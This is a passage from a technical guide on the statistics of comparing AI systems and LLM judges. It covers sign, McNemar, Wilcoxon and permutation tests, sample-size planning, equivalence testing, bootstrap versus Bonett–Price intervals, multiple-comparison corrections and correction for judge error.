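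Ties affect these measures very differently. The table keeps the 22 wins and 10 losses and changes only the number of ties:

| | No ties | 8 ties | 368 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 32 | 40 | 400 |
| Win rate | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.515 |
| Net advantage | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Win-to-loss ratio | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| d_z | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| p-value, exact sign test | 0.0501 | 0.0501 | 0.0501 |

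With 368 ties, most users would never notice the difference between the systems, yet the win ratio and the p-value are the same as with no ties. A report that gives only "2.2 times as many wins, p = 0.05" could describe any of the three columns.

Verbal labels for effect sizes are not much help. Cohen (1988), in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, suggests calling a 55:45 split small, 65:35 medium and 75:25 large, though he notes that 55:45 is a landslide in a US presidential election. The new system won 69% of the decisive pairs, which is between medium and large. But the usual labels for standardised differences are 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large, which puts a d_z of 0.35 between small and medium. Lakens calls those values arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the literature and explaining its practical consequences.

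### Five p-values for one result

The sign test is used to assess whether wins and losses are equally likely. It uses only the direction of each difference, as Dixon and Mood (1946) describe in *The Statistical Sign Test*. It therefore suits side-by-side verdicts, which don't show how much better the winning answer was. It is probably the oldest statistical test. Hemelrijk (1952), in *A Theorem on the Sign Test When Ties Are Present*, traces it to John Arbuthnot in 1710.

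The test leaves out the 8 ties and treats each of the remaining 32 pairs as a fair coin toss, as in the earlier example of 60 wins in 100. The probability of exactly k wins is then C(32, k) / 2³², where C(32, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 32. The probabilities for 22 to 32 wins add up to 0.02505. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the baseline's favour gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0501.

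The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result. The probability of exactly 22 wins is 0.0150, so the mid-p value is 2 × (0.02505 − 0.0075) = 0.035.

McNemar's test replaces the coin-toss probabilities with a smooth curve. With b wins and c losses, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (22 − 10)² / 32 = 4.5,

and the chi-square curve gives a p-value of 0.034. Some textbooks add a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the gap between wins and losses to allow for counts being whole numbers. The statistic is then 11² / 32 = 3.78, and the p-value is 0.052.

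The paired t-test uses all 40 codes, including the zeros. It divides the mean by its standard error:

t = 0.30 / (0.853 / √40) = 0.30 / 0.135 = 2.22.

For 40 questions this gives a p-value of 0.032. The 95% confidence interval is 0.30 ± 2.02 × 0.135, or 0.03 to 0.57, which corresponds to a win rate between 0.51 and 0.79. The multiplier is 2.02 rather than 1.96 because the analyst estimates the standard deviation from a small sample. Bowyer and colleagues point out that if a test and an interval use the same formula, the p-value is below 0.05 exactly when the 95% interval excludes zero.

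| Test | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sign test | 22 of 32 | 0.0501 |
| Mid-p sign test | 22 of 32 | 0.035 |
| McNemar's test | 4.50 | 0.034 |
| McNemar's test with continuity correction | 3.78 | 0.052 |
| Paired t-test | 2.22 | 0.032 |

### Why the tests fall on both sides of 0.05

The five tests disagree only about the observed split of 22 wins and 10 losses. Changing one verdict in either direction would bring them into agreement. All five would give a p-value below 0.05 with 23 wins and 9 losses, and none would with 21 wins and 11 losses.

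Wins are whole numbers, so the exact p-value changes in steps. For 32 decisive pairs, it is 0.0501 at 22 wins and 0.020 at 23. An analyst who requires a p-value below 0.05 therefore needs 23 wins, and will raise a false alarm in only 2.0% of comparisons between equal systems, less than half the 5% that the threshold allows. The stricter requirement makes the test more likely to miss real differences. The mid-p test, the plain McNemar test and the t-test all give p-values below 0.05 at 22 wins, which brings the false-alarm rate to 5.01%. The continuity correction makes McNemar's test approximate the exact test, so the corrected test is also conservative.

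Medical data show the same pattern. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) discusses 161 cancer patients who were assessed for complete response before and after further treatment. Sixteen gained a complete response and six lost one. The p-value is 0.033 with the plain McNemar test, 0.035 with mid-p and 0.053 with the exact test.

Fagerland and colleagues then calculated false-alarm rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's rate never rose above 3.7%. The plain McNemar test exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p test never exceeded 5%, though it has no mathematical guarantee. Its rate is slightly too high at 32 decisive pairs, but the number of decisive pairs varies between experiments, and lower rates at other numbers offset the excess. Fagerland and colleagues recommend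 the mid-p test, or the plain McNemar test if small violations are acceptable, and advise against ever using the exact and continuity-corrected versions. That advice is sound for most product comparisons, but a team that needs a guaranteed limit on false alarms still has a reason to use the exact test.

The analyst has to choose the test before seeing the verdicts, because a p-value describes how often a fixed procedure would produce such a result by chance. In this example, choosing among these five tests afterwards would raise the false-alarm rate only from 2.0% to 5.0%. Choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing which system is ahead does more harm, because a one-sided test looks for an advantage in only one direction and so halves the p-value. With the mid-p test, even a 21–11 split then becomes significant (p = 0.040), and the false-alarm rate is 11%.

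Deciding when to stop based on the results also raises the chance of a false alarm. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that anyone who keeps collecting data until the result is significant will eventually succeed, whether or not there is a difference. An analyst who tests after each of five equal batches of questions and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. A written plan should therefore fix the number of questions, the test and its direction, and the treatment of ties.

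### What to do with ties

Counting a tie as half a win is reasonable in a win rate but not in a sign test. Hemelrijk reports that Dixon and Mood proposed counting half of the ties as wins and half as losses. In the example, this gives 26 wins and 14 losses and raises the exact p-value from 0.0501 to 0.081.

Splitting the ties evenly raises the p-value because the calculation treats all 40 pairs as coin tosses, even though the 8 ties always split 4–4. It therefore overstates how much the lead could vary by chance. Hemelrijk proved that any result significant with the ties split is also significant at the same threshold with them left out. Dropping ties therefore makes the test more likely to detect a real difference, and this benefit grows with the share of ties.

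The t-test can include ties as zeros, which reduce both the mean and the standard deviation. Its p-value is about 0.03 in all three columns of the earlier table.

Averaging verdicts over both answer orders or several repeats can produce fractional codes. If the judge prefers the new system in one order and declares a tie in the other, the question's average code is +0.5, which the sign test counts as a full win and the t-test counts as half a win. A test that takes size into account is better when the strength of each preference should matter.

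### Right and wrong answers

McNemar's test first appeared as a way to compare two percentages measured on the same people, in McNemar's *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947). It applies equally to two systems whose answers a judge has marked separately as right or wrong. Here are invented results for 120 questions:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
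|---|---|---|
| New system right | 70 | 22 |
| New system wrong | 10 | 18 |

The new system is right on 92 questions (77%) and the baseline on 80 (67%). Only the new system is right on 22 questions, and only the baseline is right on 10. Statisticians call these 32 questions discordant pairs. They correspond to decisive pairs in side-by-side judgement, and the other 88 correspond to ties because they don't favour either system. McNemar's statistic is again (22 − 10)² / 32 = 4.5, with a p-value of 0.034, and the exact and mid-p results are also unchanged.

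The p-values match, but the net advantage is 12/120, or 10 percentage points, compared with 30 points in the 40-question example. The "ties" also mean something different, because two answers that are both right may still differ greatly in clarity or coverage, and a side-by-side judge might have preferred one of them.

An unpaired test, which treats the 77% and the 67% as coming from two separate sets of questions, would give a p-value of 0.086.

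### Graded scores: the Wilcoxon test

When a judge scores each answer separately on a scale, the differences have sizes as well as directions. Suppose the new system's scores minus the baseline's on ten questions are

+3, +2, +2, +1, +1, +1, 0, −1, −1, −2.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Edge and colleagues used for GraphRAG, ranks the nine non-zero differences by size. Five differences have size 1 and would occupy ranks 1 to 5, so each receives the average, 3. The three of size 2 would occupy ranks 6 to 8, so each receives 7. The one of size 3 receives rank 9.

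The ranks of the positive differences add up to 9 + 7 + 7 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 32, and those of the negative differences to 7 + 3 + 3 = 13. If neither system had an advantage, each sum would average 22.5. Some software also ranks the zero difference, then leaves it out of the sums. That gives 38 and 16 here and hardly changes the p-value.

The matching effect size is the rank-biserial correlation, which Kerby computes as r = f − u, where f is the favourable share of the rank total and u the unfavourable share. Here r = 32/45 − 13/45 = 0.42. It ranges from −1, when every difference favours the baseline, to 1, when every difference favours the new system. A value of 0.42 doesn't mean that the new system won 42% of questions or scored 0.42 points higher, so a report should also give the average difference, 0.6 points.

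An analyst can find the p-value by listing every possible pattern of signs. If the systems are equally good, each of the nine differences is as likely to be negative as positive, so all 2⁹ = 512 patterns are equally likely. In 85 of them, the negative ranks add up to 13 or less. Another 85 are equally extreme in the other direction, so the p-value is 170/512 = 0.33.

The Wilcoxon test assumes that if neither condition had an advantage, the paired differences would be spread symmetrically around zero. It also assumes that a three-point difference is larger than a two-point one, wherever they occur on the scale. The second assumption is doubtful for a judge that gives nearly every answer an 8 or a 9, since a drop from 9 to 6 may reflect one serious fault rather than three small ones.

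### Permutation tests

Listing the 512 patterns is an example of a permutation test, which also works with other statistics. The analyst picks a statistic, such as the average difference, and recalculates it for every possible combination of swaps, where a swap exchanges the two systems' labels on one question. If the systems are interchangeable, every combination is equally likely. The p-value is the share of combinations that give a result at least as far from zero as the observed result.

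For the ten differences, the observed total is +6. Of the 512 patterns, 176 have a total of at least +6 or at most −6, so the p-value is 0.34. With 32 decisive pairs there are over four billion patterns, so a computer would usually draw 10,000 of them at random. When verdicts are coded as +1, 0 and −1, a full permutation test gives the same p-value as the exact sign test, because randomly swapping the labels on a question is the same as tossing a coin for its verdict.

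A permutation test does not assume a normal distribution or require a formula for the standard error, but it must use the right unit of permutation. If a question has five repeated verdicts, all five must change sign together, and so must the verdicts on all questions that share a document.

These are the results of four tests on the same ten differences:

| Test | What it uses | p-value |
|---|---|---|
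| Sign test | 6 wins, 3 losses | 0.51 |
| Wilcoxon | Ranks | 0.33 |
| Permutation test of the mean | Sizes | 0.34 |
| Paired t-test | Sizes and a bell-curve assumption | 0.26 |

The d_z is 0.38, slightly larger than in the 40-question example, but ten questions are too few to distinguish it from chance. Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

Reducing graded scores to wins and losses makes an advantage harder to detect. If the differences follow a bell curve and the sample is large, the sign test, which uses only wins and losses, needs about 57% more questions than the t-test to be equally likely to detect an advantage. The Wilcoxon test needs only about 5% more. Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test for graded scores, with the sign test as a more conservative alternative, and the mid-p McNemar test for right-or-wrong results.

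The tests can also lead to different conclusions because they measure different things. For example, a system might score one point higher than the baseline on nine questions and nine points lower on the tenth, where it invents a policy. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.02 in the system's favour, although the average difference is zero. A team that cares about how often the system improves on the baseline can use the sign test, but a team worried about rare but serious failures should look at the average difference and the worst answers.

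### How many questions are enough

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect an advantage of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Lakens explains that this convention treats a false alarm as four times as serious as a miss, so it allows a 20% chance of missing a real effect but only a 5% chance of a false alarm. A team may want more power if missing an improvement would have serious consequences.

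For a sign test, let p be the new system's true share of decisive pairs. The number of decisive pairs needed for 80% power is approximately

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided threshold of 0.05 and the 0.842 from the target of 80%. For a 65:35 split, the formula is [(0.98 + 0.842 × 0.477) / 0.15]² = 84.8, or 85 pairs. Ties increase the number of questions a team must collect:

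| True split of decisive pairs | Decisive pairs needed | Questions if 20% are ties | Questions if 50% are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 47 | 59 | 94 |
| 65:35 | 85 | 107 | 170 |
| 60:40 | 194 | 243 | 388 |
| 55:45 | 783 | 979 | 1,566 |

Halving the distance from an even split roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. The last two columns matter in practice because the textbooks and software of the time calculated sample sizes for sign tests as if ties never occurred, as Hoover (2005) observed in *Extending Power and Sample Size Approaches Developed for McNemar's Procedure*.

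The formula uses a bell curve, so an exact test with a strict threshold needs a few more pairs. The exact test's power also doesn't rise smoothly with the number of pairs. Cohen's tables use the attainable threshold nearest to 0.05, which is 0.065 for 50 pairs and 0.036 for 52. As a result, power against a 70:30 split is 86% with 50 pairs but only 81% with 52.

The same tables show that the 40-question study had low statistical power. With 32 decisive pairs and a threshold of 22 wins for significance, its power was 64% for a true 70:30 split, 40% for 65:35 and 21% for 60:40. Requiring a p-value below 0.05 from the exact test raises the threshold to 23 wins and lowers the power to about 49% for a 70:30 split and 26% for 65:35.

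A paired t-test requires roughly 7.85 / d_z² + 2 questions for 80% power, which is 66 for a d_z of 0.35 and 198 for a d_z of 0.2.

With 125 questions, the number many builders of graph-based systems use, a comparison has 80% power to detect a true split of about 62:38 if there are no ties. PathRAG's builders reported win rates of 55% to 64% over LightRAG, and as expected, most of those results were not individually significant. Han and colleagues apparently used 34 queries for meeting transcripts, which is enough to detect only a split of about 73:27 or wider with the same power.

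When no formula fits the design, an analyst can estimate power by simulation, as Card and colleagues describe. The analyst chooses the test, assumes a true effect and a share of ties, and generates thousands of simulated data sets of the planned size. The estimated power is the share of these data sets in which the test is significant and the effect is in the right direction. The simulation can include repeats, both answer orders and unequal scores.

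The hardest step in a power calculation is choosing the effect to assume. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of values, guided by earlier results or a pilot study. Another useful guide is the smallest improvement that would justify the new system's cost, because a study doesn't need to detect anything smaller. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the observed effect after the study, because that figure is only the p-value in another form.

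### Why significant results from small samples exaggerate

A small study can reach significance only if its observed effect is large. With 32 decisive pairs, the new system needs at least 22 wins, or 69%. If its true win rate is 60%, every significant result in its favour must overstate the advantage.

If the new system's true share of wins is 60%, it would reach the 22 wins needed for significance in about 20% of studies. Its average share in those studies would be 72%, a lead of 22 points over an even split, compared with a true lead of 10. The other 80% of studies would show smaller leads or none. If teams publish only the significant results, readers will see a series of shares near 72% and conclude that they confirm each other.

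Card and colleagues give an example in which two models' answers are scored right or wrong. The scores agree on 90% of 500 questions, and one model is truly two percentage points more accurate. The scores differ on only about 50 questions, so the test has about 25% power. Statistically significant estimates of the difference average 1.9 times its true size, or nearly four points. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80%, and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

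When a study has very low statistical power, a significant result can favour the worse system. If the true split is 55:45 and there are 32 decisive pairs, about one in 15 significant results will do so.

Exaggeration also explains why significant results often fail to replicate. Even if the observed 69% win rate were exactly right, a second study with 32 decisive pairs would reach 22 wins only 58% of the time. With 16 pairs, significance by the mid-p test would take 12 wins, which the new system would reach about 41% of the time. Cohen cites research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which most psychologists expected a barely significant result to be significant again even with half the sample. A team that tries many prompts and keeps the one with the best significant result should therefore expect that prompt's lead to shrink on new questions.

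### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

Now suppose the new system is cheaper, and the team hopes to show that it is just as good. It wins 17 of the 40 questions, loses 15 and ties 8. The exact p-value is 0.86, but this does not show that the systems perform equally well.

The 95% interval for the net advantage runs from −0.24 to 0.34, so the data are compatible with both a large loss of quality and a large gain. A high p-value means only that the study did not detect a difference, and a study this small would miss many differences that matter.

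Cohen describes a survey of 54 psychology articles from 1984 that found this mistake in seven of them. The researchers had set out to show that there was no effect and took a non-significant result as confirmation. The median power of those tests to detect a medium effect was 25%, so at least half of them would have missed such an effect at least 75% of the time.

To support a claim of equality, the team first has to set an equivalence margin, the range of differences too small to matter in practice to its users. This might be a net advantage between −0.10 and 0.10, or a win rate between 0.45 and 0.55. The team can claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level, one against each end of the margin, which is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies inside it.

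In the example, the 90% interval is −0.19 to 0.29, which extends beyond the margin of 0.10 on both sides, so the team can't claim equivalence. If the systems really are equal and 20% of verdicts are ties, the team would need about 685 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Doubling the margin to 0.20 would cut this to about 170, but the team would be treating a win rate of 0.40 as equal. The team must choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it could always pick one wide enough to claim equivalence.

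Often the team needs to show only that the cheaper system is not much worse, which is called non-inferiority, so it tests only the lower end of the margin. If the systems are equal and the margin is 0.10, about 495 questions are enough for 80% power.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test is easier to pass with a poor judge. A judge that picks winners at random will produce a win rate near 0.5 for any two systems, and with enough questions the confidence interval will fit inside the equivalence margin. A team that claims equivalence should therefore show that its judge can detect real differences, for example by including some answers that the team has deliberately made worse.

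## Simulation studies of small-sample tests and intervals

In the example with 22 wins and 10 losses, five tests gave p-values, some below 0.05 and some above, and the verdicts don't show which test to trust. A simulation can help because the researcher chooses the true difference between two systems. A computer generates thousands of small data sets from that difference, and the researcher applies each method to all of them. The researcher then counts how often a 95% interval contains the true difference (the interval's coverage) and how often a test gives a significant result when the systems are equal.

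These counts have their own random error. A coverage of c estimated from R data sets has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/R). For a coverage of 95%, that is 1.3 percentage points with 300 data sets and 0.6 with 1,500. *Comparing variable and feature selection strategies for prediction* used 1,500 data sets for this reason. Such planning is rare. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* reviewed 87 simulation studies that reported their number of repetitions, and only four justified it.

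### Intervals for a single share

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each accuracy and test size they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers, 80,000 sets in all. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed accuracy, contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and even less often with fewer questions.

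The 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, and most of the shortfall comes from accuracies near 0% or 100%. By exact calculation, the interval for 100 questions covers a true share of 50% in 94.3% of samples, but covers a true share of 95% in only 88%. The low coverage therefore matters less for a win rate near 50% than for the rate of a rare event, such as an answer with an invented citation.

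The formula fails when every answer is right, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. A system with a true accuracy of 95% will answer every question correctly in 36% of 20-question samples, and each time the interval will contain only 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals, and others that extended above 100%, in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

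They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval for an observed share p and n questions is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For 22 wins in 32 decisive pairs, p is 0.6875, z²/(2n) is 0.060 and z²/n is 0.120. The centre is 0.7475/1.120 = 0.667 and the margin is 0.153, so the interval runs from 0.51 to 0.82. It excludes 0.5, in agreement with the plain McNemar test.

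The other alternative is Bayesian. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the data. After S right answers in n, the result is a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. The three methods differ most on small tests with extreme results:

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
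| 20 of 20 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.85 to 1.05 | 0.76 to 0.99 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.69 |

Both alternatives had close to the right coverage at every test size. The Bayesian interval was guaranteed to have the right coverage on average, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they drew them from narrower ranges, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, but this problem shrank quickly as questions were added.

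Both formulas need exactly two outcomes. They suit right-or-wrong answers and decisive pairs, but not a win rate that counts ties as 0.5.

### A Bayesian interval for paired answers

Bowyer and colleagues simulated two systems answering the same questions. They drew a true accuracy for each system and a correlation between the two systems, usually positive. For each question, they drew one number per system from a pair of bell curves with that correlation, and marked a system right if its number was above zero. Each curve was centred so that the chance of a number above zero equalled the system's accuracy.

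Their paired interval works backwards from the results. The computer draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, and weights each one by how well it predicts the data. In the earlier example of 120 questions, the weight is

P(both right)⁷⁰ × P(only new right)²² × P(only baseline right)¹⁰ × P(both wrong)¹⁸.

The computer then redraws combinations in proportion to their weights. The interval spans the middle 95% of the differences in accuracy. The probability that the new system is better is the share of redrawn combinations in which it is more accurate, and a p-value can't provide this probability.

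On small samples, this interval had roughly the right coverage, while the normal-theory and bootstrap intervals had coverage that was far too low. In additional tests with fixed accuracies, the paired normal-theory interval did about as well as the Bayesian one when the systems were equally accurate, but did relatively worse as the difference in accuracy grew.

### A wider comparison of methods

Arawjo ran a larger set of simulations in 2026 to choose the default methods for evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations covered right-or-wrong results, scores from 0 to 1 and ratings from 1 to 5, mostly with 15 to 100 questions. Arawjo made some data sets deliberately difficult, with pass rates as low as 2%, scores piled up at one end of the scale, or nearly all disagreements in one system's favour. Arawjo also drew small samples from large sets of real benchmark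 results and treated the average of the full set as the true value.

These are the resulting recommendations for comparing two systems on the same questions:

| Data | Interval for the difference | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Bonett–Price | Mid-p McNemar |
| Scores from 0 to 1 | t-interval on a transformed scale | Wilcoxon |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | Bayesian, with a weak starting assumption about the mean and spread | Wilcoxon |

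The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary question to each side's wins. With b wins, c losses and n questions, let p₁ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and p₂ = (c + 1)/(n + 2). The interval is

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/(n + 2)].

For 22 wins, 10 losses and 8 ties, p₁ is 23/42 and p₂ is 11/42, so the interval is 0.286 ± 0.258, or 0.03 to 0.54, compared with 0.03 to 0.57 for the paired t-interval. The formula was designed for right-or-wrong answers, where a win means only the new system was right. It works equally well on side-by-side verdicts, because they also take three values, but Arawjo leaves win rates to future work.

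The evidence for the recommended tests is less decisive than the table suggests. On right-or-wrong data, the mid-p test raised false alarms in 1.9% of simulated comparisons between equal systems and detected 33% of real differences, compared with 1.0% and 28% for the exact test. The Wilcoxon test and the t-test detected slightly more, 35% and 37%, and kept false alarms below 5% on average. Arawjo chose mid-p partly because it contradicts the Bonett–Price interval less often than the Wilcoxon test does. Fagerland and colleagues had also favoured mid-p. On ratings from 1 to 5, the t-test detected 49% of differences and the Wilcoxon test 47%, so a team already planning to use either test has little reason to switch.

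### The dispute over the bootstrap

To make a bootstrap interval, a computer draws n questions at random from the n in the data, with repeats allowed, and calculates the average difference. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. A variant called BCa adjusts the end points for bias and skew.

The bootstrap is popular because it needs no formula for the standard error. The software package *evalci* (2026) reports a bootstrap interval with every paired test. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) calls the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap particularly useful when a sample is small and asymmetric. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) suggests a paired t-test or a paired bootstrap for graded scores. But Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 questions.

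The case against them is clearest for right-or-wrong data. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, in per cent:

| Interval | Simulated, 15 questions | Simulated, 50 | Simulated, 100 | Real results, 15 | Real results, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 62.9 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 83.0 | 95.5 |
| BCa bootstrap | 55.1 | 77.9 | 85.6 | 78.2 | 94.5 |
| Bayesian paired | 98.6 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 97.1 | 96.2 |
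| Bonett–Price | 99.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 | 98.2 | 96.8 |

BCa, the variant recommended for small samples, did worse than the plain bootstrap. In one of the simulated cases, the baseline alone is right on 8% of questions and the new system alone is never right. In 29% of samples of 15 questions, the two systems do not differ on any question. The bootstrap then resamples only zeros and returns an interval from 0 to 0, which misses the true difference. For the same data, the Bonett–Price interval is −0.16 to 0.16, which contains the true difference.

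The shortfall is much smaller with graded scores. The plain bootstrap covered the true difference in about 91% to 92% of simulations with 15 questions and about 95% with 100. With 15 questions, its intervals are about 12% too narrow because it in effect uses a multiplier of 1.96 instead of the t-interval's 2.14 and slightly underestimates the spread. In theory, such intervals should cover the true difference about 92% of the time on normally distributed data. The ordinary t-interval, which any spreadsheet can calculate, covered it in 94% to 95% of simulations at both sizes.

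The two sides therefore disagree less than their advice suggests. Kotawala's simulations used 500 questions, and Arawjo's warning doesn't apply at that size. Arawjo found that no bootstrap reached 95% coverage on paired right-or-wrong data, even with 100 questions, but this held for the simulated cases and not for the real benchmark results. For fewer than 100 questions, the bootstrap still has no advantage over the alternatives in the table and can be badly wrong.

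Even a large sample can leave a result borderline. Kotawala describes two models that differ by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. The plain McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.049, the exact test gives 0.054, and the bootstrap interval includes zero.

### Bonett–Price or the Bayesian paired interval

Arawjo also reports that the Bonett–Price interval outperforms the Bayesian paired interval of Bowyer and colleagues. In the worst simulated case, coverage was 91.7% for Bonett–Price and 89.0% for the Bayesian interval. Bonett–Price excluded zero for 1.2% of equal pairs, compared with 2.3% for the Bayesian interval.

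Neither difference is a strong reason to prefer it. Each case used 300 data sets, so a coverage near 90% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the lowest of many such figures will tend to understate the method's true coverage. Both false-alarm rates are well below 5%, and the Bayesian interval detected more of the real differences, 24% compared with 20%.

According to Arawjo, the Bayesian interval deteriorates beyond about 125 questions, probably because nearly all of the 10,000 random combinations then fit the data poorly, leaving too few to describe the plausible range. Drawing more combinations should help. Bonett–Price needs no random draws and can be calculated in one line of a spreadsheet, so it is the easier choice for a team that doesn't need the probability that one system is better.

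### What the simulated questions leave out

Measured coverage depends on the cases a researcher simulates. In the coverage table, intervals from the same bootstrap method with 15 questions contained the true value 63% of the time on invented data and 83% of the time on real benchmark results. A RAG team's questions may not resemble either. Arawjo found no large benchmark with ratings from 1 to 5, so the advice for such ratings is based only on invented data.

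Most of these simulations also assume that the questions are independent. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions that come in groups of varying difficulty, such as several questions about the same document. The usual correction enlarges the standard error according to how strongly results within a group are correlated. On small samples, intervals with this correction still contained the true value too rarely. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage, and its coverage stayed close to right when the accuracies came from a different range than the model assumed.

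Simulations of this kind cannot show whether the judge's scores are correct, because even an interval with perfect coverage is an interval for the judge's long-run win rate, including any bias in it.

### Correcting for several comparisons

Even when a test has the right error rate for one comparison, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose a team compares two equal systems on four criteria and tests each at the 0.05 level. If the criteria were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Real criteria overlap, so the chance is usually lower, but still above 5%.

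If the four p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, three of the differences look significant before correction. The table applies Holm's procedure, the correction from the GraphRAG evaluation, and the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method:

| p-value | Holm's multiplier | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
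| 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With Holm's procedure, only the first criterion remains significant. If the team had named one main criterion before seeing the results, that criterion's p-value would have needed no correction.

When a team compares three or more systems with one another, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure for fewer than 30 questions. This procedure rules out impossible combinations of equalities. If A and B differ, C can't equal both, so after the first significant result among three systems, at most one of the two remaining equalities can be true. Shaffer's procedure therefore multiplies the p-values by 3, 1 and 1, while Holm's uses 3, 2 and 1. This doesn't work for four criteria on one pair of systems, because any combination of the criteria could show no difference. For 30 or more questions, Arawjo prefers the Romano–Wolf procedure unless one outcome is very rare. Romano–Wolf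 uses resampling to account for the overlap between comparisons. The choice matters little in practice. On right-or-wrong data, the chance of separating the best system from all the others was 21.9% with Holm and 22.8% with both Shaffer and Romano–Wolf.

Intervals need a similar correction. The Šidák method raises the confidence level of each of m intervals to 0.95^(1/m). For four intervals, this level is 98.7%, which increases the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.49 and makes each interval 27% wider.

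### Eight prompts and 20 questions

Arawjo demonstrated the problem with eight prompts for a small model that sorts customer-support tickets into categories. Arawjo had 120 tickets with known answers and treated each prompt's accuracy on all 120 as its true accuracy. Arawjo then drew 20 tickets at random, 5,000 times, to simulate a developer who had collected only 20.

The prompt with the highest score was not the best one 43% of the time. That figure includes cases where it was only slightly worse than the best, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a developer would lose by choosing it.

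Eight prompts make 28 pairs. Before any correction, the plain bootstrap interval contained the true difference on 88% of draws and the BCa interval on 82%. Even after a Šidák correction, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals missed its true difference on about 90% of draws. With the same correction, at least one Bonett–Price interval missed on only 0.6% of draws, but these intervals had very low power and ruled out the worst prompt on just 3% of draws.

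With 80 tickets, the corrected Bonett–Price intervals ruled out the worst prompt 97% of the time, along with about two of the others, and never ruled out the best one in 1,500 draws. A developer who collects 80 new tickets should expect somewhat weaker results. If no ticket appeared twice in a draw, each sample contained two thirds of the tickets that defined the truth, so its results would be closer to the truth than a fresh sample's.

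## Correcting a comparison for the judge's errors

Judging more answers makes a judge's average more precise but doesn't remove its bias. To correct the average, a team needs people to label some of the answers so it can measure how often the judge is wrong and in which direction.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge that marks answers as right or wrong can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers that it marks as right, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong. If θ is the true share of right answers, the share that the judge marks as right will on average be

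p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

With θ = 0.60, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.65, the measured score is 0.54 + 0.14 = 0.68. Out of every 100 answers, the judge rejects 6 right ones and accepts 14 wrong ones, so the score is 8 points too high.

Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

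θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is 0.33 / 0.55 = 0.60. Epidemiologists proposed the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It also works for win rates without ties. Sensitivity is then the judge's accuracy on pairs where people prefer the new system, and specificity is its accuracy on pairs where they prefer the baseline.

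The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures the quality of the judge. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. A low J makes the corrected score very uncertain, because the formula divides by it. If people have labelled m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, and the judge has marked n others, the squared standard error is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J².

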